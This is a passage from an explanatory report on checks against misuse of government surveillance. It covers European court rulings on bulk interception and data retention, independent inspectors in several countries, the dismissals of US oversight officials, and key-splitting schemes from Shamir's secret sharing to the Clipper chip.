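- a duty to consider people's privacy before sending intelligence abroad
- an effective review after the event.

The judges gave little weight to the missing rule on destruction, which affected few people, and more to the absence of effective review. Individuals could complain to the inspectorate, but it was reviewing operations it had supervised, and it told them only that it had carried out a check. The government reported 141 such checks between 2009 and 2018, none of which had found improper collection. Complainants could not tell whether the agency had behaved well or the inspectors were reluctant to find fault with their own work.

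Sweden changed its law in 2024, and the changes included a rule on destroying material that contains no personal data, according to the Council of Europe's *Sweden*. The Committee of Ministers, where member governments check that states carry out judgments, closed the case in June 2025, almost 17 years after the complaint was filed.

### Did the court accept mass surveillance?

In his opinion in the British case, Judge Paulo Pinto de Albuquerque wrote that the European Court of Human Rights had "opened the gates for an electronic 'Big Brother' in Europe", and he called the EU's court "the lighthouse for privacy rights". According to The Independent's *Judge warns of electronic ‘Big Brother’ across Europe*, he added that only seven European states practised untargeted interception, and that it was ineffective and wasteful. He would have allowed agencies to search cables only for people they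 already had reason to suspect.

He also objected that the majority had no evidence of how Sweden's Foreign Intelligence Court applied its strictest rule, which lets the agency use a selector for a named person only if it is of "exceptional importance". They also assumed that the agency kept proper logs, although no statute required it to. He noted that the strict rule covered automated collection but not later searches of the collected data. Section 702 has a similar gap. He regarded the Swedish court as a political body, since the government appoints its members for renewable four-year terms and many of its lay members are former politicians. The majority considered it independent because the terms are fixed by law and nobody may interfere with its decisions.

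The majority's main reply was that states need bulk interception to discover unknown threats and that no alternative would be sufficient. A rule requiring suspicion would in effect ban it. In the Swedish case, the Dutch government also argued that bulk interception need not be more intrusive for the individual than a police phone tap, because police listen to nearly everything on a tapped phone, while analysts read only a small part of what a bulk system collects. This is persuasive about an ordinary person's privacy today, but it does not address capture, because the people who control the system could later change what analysts read.

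Pinto de Albuquerque was wrong to suggest that the court had only just allowed bulk interception, because it had accepted the German system 15 years earlier. His complaint about evidence is harder to answer, because the judges ruled on whether bulk interception was necessary without testing the claim, and they accepted the Swedish government's description of practices they had not examined. Some legal scholars argue that the court has stopped asking whether mass surveillance is proportionate and now only checks procedures. Others object to particular relaxations. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) criticises the judges for no longer treating access to stored data as a separate interference with privacy. Two years earlier, the American appeals court in Hasbajrami's case had moved towards treating such access as separate. In practice the difference may be small, because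 the Strasbourg court demands safeguards at every stage.

The court has since set some limits on substance. In *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024), a Telegram user challenged a Russian law that required messaging services to store all users' messages for six months and records of them for a year, and to give the authorities the means to decrypt them. Telegram said it could not decrypt the end-to-end encrypted chats of six suspects without weakening security for everybody, and most cryptographers agree. The court held that a duty to decrypt is disproportionate if it weakens encryption for all users. It also held that generalised access to the content of messages without sufficient safeguards destroys the essence of the right to private life. The wording leaves room for argument about which safeguards would be sufficient.

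### The German court's stricter version

In May 2020, a year before the Strasbourg judgments, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court accepted bulk interception but imposed tighter limits on it. Reporters Without Borders and several foreign journalists had challenged the law on foreign surveillance by the Federal Intelligence Service, the BND. Parliament had assumed that the German constitution did not protect foreigners abroad, but the court held that it did, because the constitution binds German officials wherever they act. Section 702 rests on the opposite assumption about foreigners. The Strasbourg court moved closer to the German view in 2023, when it ruled for two people who lived outside Britain and had complained about British interception. In *Judgment says that UK cannot digitally spy on people outside its borders*, Privacy International, the advocacy group involved, called the ruling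 a significant milestone.

The German judges said parliament must define the purposes of surveillance precisely and limit the volume of data, and the BND must filter out domestic messages. The BND may pass information about a person to the police only to protect especially important interests, and only when there are concrete signs of danger or crime. This blocks the usual route to mission expansion, in which another agency asks for data that already exists. The court also required continuous independent oversight by one body that works like a court and another that inspects the BND's operations.

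Parliament rewrote the law in 2021 and created an Independent Control Council to provide that supervision. To meet the court's requirement on volume, it limited the BND to 30 per cent of existing telecommunications networks. The limit applies to networks worldwide, so critics doubt that the agency would ever come near it, and it probably restrains the BND little. In 2024 the same court found faults in a different law, which covered the interception of international traffic to detect cyberattacks, and gave parliament until the end of 2026 to correct them.

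### The EU court and retained records

The Court of Justice of the European Union decides what EU law requires, and its main surveillance cases concern data retention rather than bulk interception. In data retention, governments order phone and internet companies to keep records of who contacted whom, when and from where, so that officials can ask for them later. If a state intercepts a cable itself without placing any duty on a company, EU privacy law generally does not apply, and Article 8 and the national constitution govern instead.

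In *Digital Rights Ireland* (2014) the court struck down an EU directive that required companies to keep everybody's records for six months to two years. In *Tele2 Sverige* (2016) it ruled that member states could not impose such general retention to fight crime. Several governments argued that they needed the records for national security, and in *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) the court allowed an exception. A state may order companies to keep all users' traffic and location records if it has solid grounds to believe that it faces a serious threat to national security, and the threat is genuine and either present or foreseeable. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, although the state may renew it. A court or independent body must be able to review the order and issue a binding decision.

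The rules for the main kinds of record differ:

| Records that companies must keep | To meet a serious threat to national security | To fight serious crime | To fight ordinary crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everybody's traffic and location data | Yes, for a limited time and under review | No | No |
| Traffic and location data for certain places or groups of people | Yes | Yes | No |
| Internet addresses of everybody who goes online | Yes | Yes, for a limited time | Since 2024, yes, if companies store them strictly apart from other data |
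| Names of subscribers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

In a 2022 case the court blocked an obvious route for mission expansion, which was to let police use phone records that companies already held for national security. Governments had argued for this access in the case of Graham Dwyer, an Irish architect appealing against a murder conviction that rested partly on his phone's location records. The court refused because such access would have defeated the ban on general retention of records for fighting crime. Irish courts later upheld Dwyer's conviction, but in another case the rule could let a murderer go free. The rule has this drawback because it actually restricts what police can use, whereas officials can read a purpose clause broadly.

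### What if the threat never ends?

Bostrom's argument for monitoring concerns threats that would last as long as the knowledge behind them, such as a small group's ability to make a devastating pathogen with common equipment. The EU court's exception fits such threats badly. The judges said that a threat to national security differs from the general and permanent risk of serious disturbances, that sufficiently concrete circumstances must have arisen, and that retention may not become systematic. A government could probably meet these conditions if it had found a group trying to obtain a pathogen, but probably not by pointing out that someone might be trying.

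The rule therefore depends more on evidence of a threat than on its size. Suppose a known terrorist cell has a 50 per cent chance of killing 100 people, while an unknown attacker has a 1 per cent chance each year of killing 10 million. The expected deaths are 50 from the cell and 100,000 a year from the unknown attacker, yet only the cell clearly justifies general retention. Someone who accepts Bostrom's argument will think the unknown attacker justifies it more. The reply is that nobody can check the 1 per cent estimate. A government could claim a small chance of an enormous disaster at any time, and if that were enough, it could keep the power forever.

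France shows how a time limit can weaken even when the threat is more familiar. In April 2021 its highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, accepted that terrorism and other dangers justified general retention, as long as the government regularly reassessed those dangers. Since that October, the government has issued a series of one-year orders. Each renewal is lawful if the threat continues, but together they can have the same effect as a permanent law. To stop the renewals, an independent reviewer would have to be willing to say that the threat had ended, and few officials would want to say so when an attack might follow.

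A government that fears a permanent catastrophic threat has two lawful alternatives. It could require companies to keep records only for certain places or groups, for instance around high-security laboratories, which is close to Bostrom's suggestion of starting with a few sensitive points. Or it could intercept international cables itself under the Strasbourg criteria, which allow a permanent programme if the permits expire and an independent body reviews them. Interception gives the government access to the content of messages, so it is the more dangerous option if that government wants to watch its opponents.

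### When states do not comply

The Strasbourg court can declare a violation and award money, but it cannot repeal a law. After a ruling against a state, the Committee of Ministers presses that state to change. In the Swedish case, the foundation received 52,625 euros for its legal costs and asked for nothing more. Sweden reformed its law, but states with weaker institutions have responded less well.

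Bulgaria lost a case about secret surveillance in 2007 and amended its law. In *Ekimdzhiev and Others v. Bulgaria* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights found that the new safeguards still fell short. Judges often approved surveillance without proper reasons, the supervisors were not independent enough, and the rules on access to retained phone records were inadequate. In *Green Alliance v. Bulgaria* (2026), an association challenged rules that let the security services place undercover agents inside organisations. The court treated the mere existence of the rules as an interference with rights. Vassileva (2026) stresses that the decision was unanimous and that Bulgarian law offered no effective guarantee against arbitrary action. *Kanev and Bulgarian Helsinki Committee v. Bulgaria* (2026) concerned the national security agency's refusal to disclose whether it had gathered information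 on a human rights group. The court found a violation and ruled that this finding was sufficient compensation for the non-financial harm.

In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights faulted a Hungarian law that let a minister approve surveillance without independent control. In *Szelényi and Others v. Hungary* (2026), it found that people who complained of secret surveillance still had no effective access to an independent body.

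In *Pietrzak and Bychawska-Siniarska and Others v. Poland* (2024), the court condemned three parts of Polish law, including a power to monitor foreigners suspected of terrorism for up to three months without a judge's approval. One of the applicants, Wojciech Klicki, was still calling for changes in the law in October 2026, after the government that used Pegasus had left office.

Russia openly ignored the court. Within two weeks of the Zakharov judgment, its parliament let the country's Constitutional Court declare Strasbourg rulings unenforceable. Seven months after the judgment, the president signed the storage law that led to Podchasov's case. The Council of Europe expelled Russia in 2022 for invading Ukraine, before the court ruled in Podchasov's favour.

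EU law has a stronger mechanism, because national judges must set aside domestic rules that conflict with it. Belgium's Constitutional Court struck down general data retention in 2021 after a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. This mechanism works as long as national judges are independent and willing to act.

European judgments can still help before a government has captured a system, since a complainant need not wait for proof of abuse. But they are slow even then. Green Alliance applied in 2022 and won in February 2026, about one parliamentary term later.

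## Can independent inspectors and auditors stop misuse?

European judges keep asking for an independent supervisor because whoever approves an operation rarely learns how it went. An inspector can open the agency's files afterwards and compare what officials did with what they said they would do. Inspectors in Europe and Canada regularly find carelessness and broken rules, but they have more trouble with officials who lie to them. Several American inspectors lost their jobs when a new president wanted them gone.

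### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), by Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, tried to explain why Congress seemed to take so little interest in what federal agencies did. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work and look for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, they give citizens and interest groups the means to see what the agency does and to complain, then wait for complaints. McCubbins and Schwartz thought sensible politicians would prefer fire alarms, because patrols spend most of their time on work where nothing is wrong and miss any violations outside the sample. With fire alarms, people who have been harmed find the violations themselves, largely at their own expense.

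Relying on complaints works for farm subsidies, because a farmer knows when a payment has not arrived, but it works badly for secret monitoring, because people do not know when an analyst has read their messages. Those who do complain are acting on suspicion, and they are often wrong. Sweden's 141 checks found no improper collection, but we would expect that result from such a system whether or not the agency was behaving well.

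People can complain about secret surveillance if the government tells them about it afterwards, but few governments do so willingly. British law requires the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who supervises surveillance, to inform someone of an error if it caused them significant harm and telling them is in the public interest. Public bodies and phone companies reported more than 2,000 errors in 2024. According to his office's *Annual Report of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner 2024* (2025), none of them met this test, so nobody learned of an error this way.

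The remaining people who can raise an alarm are insiders and journalists. Edward Snowden and the burglars who exposed COINTELPRO had to break the law to do so. In the Netherlands, current and former intelligence officers can lawfully report suspected wrongdoing to the CTIVD, the review committee that inspects their agency. The committee's annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025*, covers the first series of such reports. But insiders speak up too rarely to be the main safeguard, so a monitoring system needs routine inspections.

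### Designing a patrol

The easiest way to weaken inspection is to appoint a compliant inspector or dismiss one who resists. In Germany, a parliamentary committee elects the judges who supervise the foreign intelligence service to 12-year terms. In Britain, the prime minister appoints the commissioner for three years at a time, but normally cannot remove him early unless both houses of parliament agree. Even with that protection, a short renewable term gives an inspector who wants reappointment a reason to avoid quarrels.

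Access matters nearly as much. An inspector who sees only the reports an agency writes for him is in the same position as the FISA court, which learned of most violations when the government chose to reveal them. The Dutch review committee can search the agencies' systems directly, question staff under oath and enter any premises, though entering a home requires the occupant's consent. Even this helps only if the systems record what people do. The FBI's filter searches were not recorded as queries, so an inspector reading the query log would not have found them. Logs that officials cannot secretly alter would protect existing entries but would not supply missing ones.

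Most oversight bodies that can forbid an operation decide before it begins, when there is no conduct to examine. Most of those that do examine conduct can only criticise or advise.

| Body | Approves in advance | Inspects afterwards | Can it order an agency to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Investigatory Powers Commissioner | Yes | Yes | Mainly by refusing a warrant |
| Dutch approval board | Yes | No | Yes, by refusing |
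| Dutch review committee | No | Yes | Only in complaints and under a temporary law |
| German Independent Control Council | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Canadian review agency | No | Yes | No |
| US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board | No | Yes | No |

A government that cannot dismiss an oversight body can still weaken it, less visibly, by limiting its funding. The British home secretary sets the budget of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and signs many of the warrants that his judges review. She allocated £15.31 million for 2025–26, about 4 per cent less than the year before, although applications for communications records had risen 31.5 per cent between 2020 and 2024. The commissioner's office (IPCO) warned that further cuts would probably mean fewer or shallower inspections, or slower approvals for the police. Germany's Constitutional Court tried to prevent this in its 2020 ruling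 on foreign surveillance, which required that supervisors have their own budget and procedures and control their own staff.

Inspectors also need people who understand the equipment. One of the three members of the Dutch approval board is a technical expert, and the British commissioner has a panel of outside scientists whose members join some inspections.

### Britain: a minister and a judge

Under Britain's "double lock", a minister (or, for some police warrants, a chief officer) decides that the surveillance is necessary and proportionate. A judicial commissioner then reviews that decision, using the principles a court would apply to any government decision, and the warrant takes effect only if the commissioner approves it. If the commissioner refuses, the minister can ask the chief commissioner to reconsider, and that decision is final. In an emergency the minister can act alone, but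 a judicial commissioner must review the warrant within three working days.

Judicial commissioners decided roughly 7,200 requests in 2024 and refused 13, or 0.2 per cent. Eight of the refusals concerned hacking into devices. The commissioners asked for more information in another 93 cases, most of which they later approved, sometimes after changes. They approved all 27 warrants for bulk interception. The approval rate is weak evidence here, as it was for the FISA court, and the inspections are more informative.

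The commissioner's staff carried out 393 inspections that year, and the intelligence agencies' recorded errors rose from 222 to 333. Nearly two-thirds of the increase came from new audits by MI5, the domestic security service, of the reasons its staff gave for searching large personal datasets. These audits mostly found typing mistakes. A rising error count can therefore be a sign of new checks. The agencies report most errors themselves, so the count is little help in finding anything they want to hide.

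The office has also won disputes that the agencies would have preferred to avoid. In 2023 inspectors noticed that applications to the foreign secretary referred to documents they had never seen. The Foreign Office refused to hand them over, and on 3 July 2024, the day before a general election, the foreign secretary upheld the refusal. No public authority had previously denied the commissioner a document. He told the next foreign secretary that the decision was wrong and formally requested the documents under his legal powers, and they arrived in September. His power to demand them helped, and the change of minister may have helped too.

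In another dispute, the commissioner found that MI5 and GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, had disregarded an official code when asking companies to hand over communications records voluntarily. The government then dropped the relevant paragraph from the code. He had conceded that following it strictly would be unworkable, so the change was not necessarily an abuse, but it shows that a government can remove a rule after an inspector finds that its agencies have broken it.

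The Agent X case is the most damaging to the British system. Agent X was an MI5 informant whom the BBC was investigating over his treatment of a former partner. MI5 told the courts that it had kept to its policy of neither confirming nor denying that he was an agent, although one of its officers had told a BBC journalist that he was. It twice gave the commissioner's office the same false assurance. According to IPCO's *Investigatory Powers Commissioner publishes report into Agent X Investigation* (2026), the officer knew throughout what he had done, others in MI5 knew too, and the agency's file contained evidence that should have prompted further inquiry.

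Inspectors had found serious failings in MI5's handling of the informant in 2022 and demanded changes. But despite their wide legal access, they believed the lie until the journalist exposed it with a recording of one of the calls.

### The Netherlands: one board before, another after

Dutch intelligence officers need approval from a minister and then from a board, the Toetsingscommissie Inzet Bevoegdheden (TIB), to use their more intrusive powers. The board checks whether the measure is necessary, proportionate, the least intrusive that would work and as targeted as possible. Two of its members have long judicial experience and one is a technical expert. It decides about 96 per cent of requests within a week.

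The TIB found 206 of 4,615 requests unlawful in 2025, or 4.5 per cent, up from 3.6 per cent the year before. It later accepted almost 70 per cent of those after the agencies changed them, for instance by using the power against fewer people. The agencies gave up the other 60 requests or failed to justify them a second time. These made up 1.3 per cent of the total, or about one a week.

The refusal rates don't show that the Dutch board is twenty times as strict as the British judges, because the British figures include many police warrants, and British judges often send an application back for clarification where the Dutch might record a refusal. Adding the 93 requests for clarification to the 13 refusals brings the British rate to about 1.5 per cent. The Dutch figures are still more useful, because the board explains its objections. Much of the dispute concerns "non-targets", people or companies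 that the agencies don't suspect of anything but whose data might lead to somebody they do. The agencies wanted to use their powers on non-targets far more than the board would allow. A government could use this category to monitor opponents it had no grounds to suspect.

An outside check can lead an agency to check its own work less carefully. More than a quarter of the refusals at the civilian agency, the AIVD, came from avoidable slips such as missing information, which the TIB attributes partly to the agency's decision to do less legal checking of its own.

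The review committee, the CTIVD, examines what happened after approval. In 2025 it published reports on the agencies' conduct around two employees of the national counter-terrorism coordinator whom police had arrested in 2023 on suspicion of leaking state secrets. It concluded that the AIVD had acted unlawfully by passing personal data to the coordinator's office by word of mouth, through managers and outside the channels the law allows, by not recording this until four years later, and by not routinely checking that people with access to internationally classified material held the required certificate. A judge approving a warrant would not have seen any of this. The committee's other work in 2025 included an inquiry into how the agencies had dealt with critics of the government's coronavirus policy, a subject that an inspector worried about political capture should examine.

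Since July 2024, a temporary law has moved some oversight of investigations into countries with offensive cyber programmes from the approval board to the committee. Some activities in these investigations no longer need prior approval, but the committee can issue binding orders while an operation is running. Ministers can also now appeal against the board's decisions to the Council of State, the highest administrative court. The first appeal succeeded in May 2025 because the board had misunderstood how widely the minister meant the permission to apply and how the agency would reduce the data.

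The law also relaxed the rules on tapping internet cables, and the agencies tapped more of them in 2025. The board reported that the useful information obtained still looked small relative to the volume collected, and that it was still worried about the balance between intrusion and results. In a set of parliamentary questions, *Vragen van het lid Van Houwelingen (FVD)*, Van Houwelingen (2026) quoted this concern to the interior minister and asked for figures on the growth in collection. An inspector's published doubts can thus alert parliament to problems that no surveillance target could have reported.

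### Germany and Canada

Germany's Independent Control Council has the strongest powers of the six bodies but is the hardest to judge, because no widely reported case shows it stopping or exposing anything. The Berlin think tank interface points out in *Warum der Unabhängige Kontrollrat einer Reform bedarf* that the Council reviews only the technical work of the BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, meaning bulk interception and the hacking of foreigners abroad. It does not review the BND's work with human informants.

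The Council's existence has even helped the BND keep another inspector out. In late 2023 and early 2024, the federal data protection commissioner asked to see the orders behind certain hacking operations, and the agency replied that only the Council could review their legality. The commissioner sued. In March 2026 the Federal Administrative Court held that she could not enforce her inspection powers in court, according to heise online's *Federal Data Protection Commissioner cannot sue for access to BND information*. She could only lodge an objection with the Chancellery, which supervises the BND and had already rejected one. Perhaps the clearest lesson from Germany is that a power to inspect does little if the inspector cannot go to court when the agency refuses.

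Canada separates approval from review, as the Dutch do. The Intelligence Commissioner, a retired judge, decides whether ministers' reasons for authorising certain activities are reasonable. He received 14 authorisations in 2025, approved 13 and approved one in part, according to The Canadian Press (2026). The National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) examines operations afterwards, and completed nine reviews in 2024, according to its *National Security and Intelligence Review Agency Annual Report 2024* (2025). Its predecessors could each look at only part of the government. When NSIRA reviewed how the security service, CSIS, works with the signals agency, it was the first reviewer to read both sides' files. Access to both matters because mission expansion tends to happen when one agency asks another for help.

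Canada's intelligence review agency, NSIRA, recently compared two documents and found that the country's spy service, CSIS, had left 22 breaches of the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms out of its reports to the minister on possibly unlawful conduct. The law requires those reports, and the CSIS director's own annual report for 2023–24 had listed the breaches. Narcity's *Watchdog raps intelligence service over lack of reporting on possibly illegal acts* describes the finding. In 2025 CSIS adopted a broader reading of the duty, which covers Charter violations whether or not they are crimes, according to CFJC Today. NSIRA got this change without any power to give orders, but it took years of asking, since its concerns were "longstanding".

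### The US oversight board

Congress created the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board in 2004, on the recommendation of the September 11 commission, and made it an independent agency in 2007. No more than three of its five members may belong to the same party. The board can read classified files and publish its conclusions, but it cannot order an agency to do anything. Its first confirmed chair took office in May 2013, a few weeks before Snowden's leaks revealed surveillance programs for it to investigate.

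The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's two reports of 2014 show what an advisory body can do. In January, the board concluded by three votes to two that the bulk collection of phone records had no sound legal basis and should end. In July, it found the core of the Section 702 programme lawful but had doubts about some parts, including searches for Americans' messages. Both findings were more credible because the board condemned one programme and largely accepted the other. But the phone programme continued until late 2015, and the board had not uncovered either programme itself.

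On 21 January 2025, the day after Donald Trump returned to office, the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board received emails asking them to resign within two days. When they did not, the White House dismissed them. JURIST's *US federal judge rules civil liberties oversight board members were improperly fired* (2025) reports this for Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, who sued. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) notes that the third, Sharon Bradford Franklin, did not join the lawsuit. The dismissals left one Republican on a board that needs three members to vote.

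The lawsuit was about whether the statute limits the president's power to dismiss board members. The 2004 law said that members served at the president's pleasure, but Congress removed those words in 2007 without replacing them. In May 2025, according to Nonprofit Issues' *DC Court voids termination of directors*, Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the board's structure and function showed that Congress meant to limit dismissals, and that the limit was constitutional. He ordered the government to reinstate both men. The Justice Department argued on appeal that the law contains no clear protection against dismissal, as MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal* (2025) reports.

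On 1 July the D.C. Circuit suspended the reinstatement in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025). It reasoned that a law must explicitly restrict the president's power to dismiss such officials, and that the board's statute does not, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's Firing of Federal Privacy Board Democrats Reinstated*. In October the court put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided *Trump v. Slaughter*, about the dismissal of a Federal Trade Commission member, as Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025) reports. Even a defeat for the president in *Slaughter* would not have settled LeBlanc's case, because the trade commission's statute lists grounds for dismissal and the board's does not.

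Felten's term ended in January 2025, and even under Walton's order he could stay no later than 29 January 2026, so delay alone settled part of the dispute. Staff produced the 2026 report on Section 702 by themselves. They could still gather figures from the agencies, but nobody could issue a finding in the board's name or write the kind of dissent that had made the 2014 reports worth reading.

### Inspectors general

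Most large American departments also have an inspector general, an internal auditor with a right to the department's records and a duty to report to Congress as well as to its head. The Justice Department's inspector general found the errors in the Carter Page applications that four FISA judges had missed. Congress created most of these posts from 1978 onwards and let the president dismiss inspectors general as long as he gave his reasons. Since 2022 the law has required him to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons for each dismissal.

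On 24 January 2025 the White House dismissed about 17 inspectors general by email, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and the reasons that the law requires. One was Robert Storch at the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. Eight of them sued. In September Judge Ana Reyes held that the president had plainly broken the law, but she refused to reinstate them because he could have given notice and dismissed them again 30 days later. The notice rule was meant to make Congress review dismissals before they happened. A president has little reason to follow it if courts won't reinstate inspectors general who were dismissed illegally.

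The Justice Department's inspector general was not among those dismissed, and his office published its review of the FBI's searches that October. But the remaining inspectors general now know that they could be dismissed just as suddenly, and there is no way to know how many reports, if any, have gone unwritten as a result.

### What protects an inspector

Courts, legislators and rival inspectors can check one another, instead of each needing another inspector above them. In the Netherlands, the approval board can veto ministers, the Council of State can overturn the board, and the review committee examines what happened afterwards. However, since appeals to the Council began, the board has written much longer rulings, which have slowed some operations.

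Inspectors can also be too close to the agencies they oversee. In 2025 the TIB expected to find the renewal of a long-running operation unlawful under the temporary law, so it suggested that the agency apply under the ordinary law instead, and approved that request at once. The board wanted to avoid interrupting important work, and the result may well have been lawful, but an inspector who advises an agency on how to get approval is no longer entirely independent of it.

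The Dutch government plans to merge the two bodies in a reform expected in 2028. Both bodies want the merger because a single overseer could follow an operation from beginning to end. Britain has already combined the two jobs. The Strasbourg court objected to this kind of overlap in Sweden, where inspectors reviewed operations they had supervised. A merged body could reduce the problem by giving approval and complaints to different people, but one hostile round of appointments would then capture both.

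Inspectors most obviously need explicit protection against dismissal, and the American cases show that courts may not provide it if the legislature has left it out. This protection works best when someone outside the government must approve a dismissal. If a British government needed the approval of both Houses of Parliament, it would usually control the Commons but often lack a majority in the Lords, and it would have to defend the removal in public. In the United States, the Constitution may prevent Congress from protecting officials within the executive branch this way, so it might be safer to place inspectors elsewhere. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, belongs to Congress, and the president alone cannot dismiss its head.

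What happens when the post is empty may matter even more. If every member of the Dutch approval board resigned, the agencies would soon be unable to use most of their intrusive powers lawfully, so ministers have a strong reason to fill the seats. When the American board lost its members, surveillance went on as before. The law can give an advisory inspector some of the same protection by making a monitoring programme's authority depend on a regular report adopted by a quorum. The government would then have to give up the programme or change the law to get rid of its inspector.

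## Does dividing the keys among several parties prevent misuse?

Encryption can provide a stricter check than an inspector. An agency encrypts its data, and several outsiders each hold part of the key. Unless enough of them cooperate, nobody can read the data, even if the law changes. This works well against a thief or a single corrupt official, but much less well against a government that can order all the key holders to cooperate.

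### Keys and shares

Encryption scrambles a message using a key, a long secret number. If the method is sound, nobody can read the message without the key, so whoever controls the key to an archive, however large, controls who can read it. Some methods use a pair of keys, a public one that encrypts and a private one that decrypts. A monitoring system could encrypt each message on arrival, using machines that hold only the public key and so can't decrypt it.

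Somebody still has to keep the private key. In key escrow, a third party keeps a copy and hands it over on certain conditions. The word "escrow" comes from commerce. *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (National Research Council, 1996) explains that in commercial escrow, everyone involved can see the conditions and the law binds the third party to them. In key escrow, the main beneficiary is usually the government, and the key's owner may never learn that somebody has used it.

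A single keeper can lose the key or give in to pressure. Giving copies to several keepers guards against loss but lets any one of them misuse the key. Shamir solved this problem in *How to Share a Secret* (1979), which opens with eleven scientists who want a cabinet that can be opened only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks they would need 462 locks, one for each possible group of five that must be kept out, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

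Shamir replaced the locks with algebra. Two points determine a straight line, but one point does not. The secret can therefore be the place where a line starts, with each holder knowing one other point on it. Suppose the secret is 7 and the line is f(x) = 7 + 3x, where somebody has picked the 3 at random. All the sums use remainders after division by 11, so 13 becomes 2. The three shares are:

- f(1) = 10
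- f(2) = 13, which becomes 2
- f(3) = 16, which becomes 5

Any two holders can recover the secret. The first and second holders see the line go from 10 to 2 in one step, a change of −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. One step back from 10 gives 10 − 3 = 7, the secret. The second and third see a change from 2 to 5, which is also 3, and two steps back from 2 gives 2 − 6 = −4, which equals 7 modulo 11. The first and third see a change of −5, or 6 modulo 11, over two steps, so the change per step is again 3 and they also get 7.

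A single holder learns nothing about the secret. The first holder knows that the line passes through 10, but exactly one such line exists for each possible secret from 0 to 10, and all are equally likely, so a faster computer would not help. Real systems use an enormous prime number instead of 11 so that guessing is hopeless. For a threshold of three holders, the designer uses a curve that three points determine, and higher thresholds work the same way.

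The scheme also lets the organisers issue new shares of the same secret, which a thief can't combine with old ones. They can give some people more shares than others, too. In Shamir's example, any three executives of a company can sign a cheque together, but the president holds three shares and can sign alone. A government could write the same exception into a monitoring system, and outsiders who heard about a "three-person rule" couldn't tell.

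### Opening a message without rebuilding the key

In Shamir's original scheme, a device briefly rebuilds the key from the shares, uses it and destroys it. Whoever controls the device at that moment can copy the key and read everything else the key protects. Threshold decryption avoids this because the holders apply their shares to the encrypted message and never put the key together.

For example, the secret can again be 7 and the first two shares 10 and 2, but the results are now remainders after division by 23.

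1. The organisers publish 2 to the power of 7, which leaves 13. With numbers hundreds of digits long, nobody could work back from this to the secret.
2. To lock the message 4, a sender picks a random number, say 3. She sends 2³, which is 8, together with 4 × 13³, which leaves 2.
3. The first holder raises the 8 to the power of his share, 10, and gets 3. The second raises it to the power of 2 and gets 18.
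4. Anyone can now combine the two answers. Squaring the first and dividing by the second gives 12, which is the remainder of 13³. Dividing the 2 in the scrambled message by 12 gives back the message, 4.

Step 4 works because twice the first share minus the second is 18, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 11. The holders do Shamir's calculation in the exponents, so nobody sees the result. This opens one message, and anyone who wants to read the next has to ask the holders again. One system for screening DNA orders uses a related principle, with a key divided among several servers.

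### Three of five

The designer has to choose how many key holders must agree. Requiring more of them makes misuse harder, but it also makes proper requests harder to approve. As an invented example, suppose there are five holders. Each gives in to improper pressure with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and is available for a proper request with probability 0.9.

| Holders who must agree | Chance that enough give in | The same, with a 0.1 chance that one party controls all five | Chance that a proper request succeeds |
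|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.71 | over 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.34 | over 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0.007 | 0.11 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.0003 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

Requiring three of the five parties to agree looks like a good choice. It cuts the risk of misuse from 20 per cent with a single holder to about 6 per cent, and proper requests still succeed 99 per cent of the time. Requiring all five would make misuse very unlikely, but two in five proper requests would fail.

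The third column assumes a 10 per cent chance that somebody controls all the holders together, because they have the same employer or because one order can bind them all. With a threshold of three of five, the risk then rises to about 15 per cent (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.058). Neither raising the threshold nor adding more holders of the same kind can bring it below 10 per cent. Most of the remaining risk comes from what the holders have in common, so a designer gains more by choosing one holder outside the government's control than five under it.

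If a key is divided and every part is required, losing one part can block everyone, even when the holders are chosen by experts. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research, the main scholarly society for cryptography, divided the key to its own election among three trustees and required all three to open the result. One trustee lost his part, so the society had to run the election again, and it changed the rule to require only two of the three.

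### The Clipper chip

The US government tried to introduce divided keys nationally with the Clipper chip, which it announced in April 1993. The chip scrambled phone calls with a secret cipher designed by the NSA and let the government unscramble them. AT&T had been about to sell a phone encryption device without government access. Blaze (2011) recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* that officials persuaded the company to switch to Clipper and agreed to buy a large number of the devices.

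The fullest account of the safeguards is *Key Escrowing Today*, by Denning and Smid. Smid managed the programme and Denning was one of its outside reviewers. Each chip had its own key, which a computer split in two when technicians programmed the chip. Neither half gave any information about the whole key. Officers from two agencies had to watch the programming, and each agency took away one encrypted half on a floppy disk.

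At the start of every call, the chip transmitted its serial number and the key to that call, encrypted with the chip's own key. Police with a wiretap order could read the serial number and ask both agencies for their halves of the chip's key. A special machine then combined the halves, and the police had to erase the combined key when their authorisation ended. Whoever programmed the chips could not hold the halves, and the agencies that held them were not allowed to decrypt anything.

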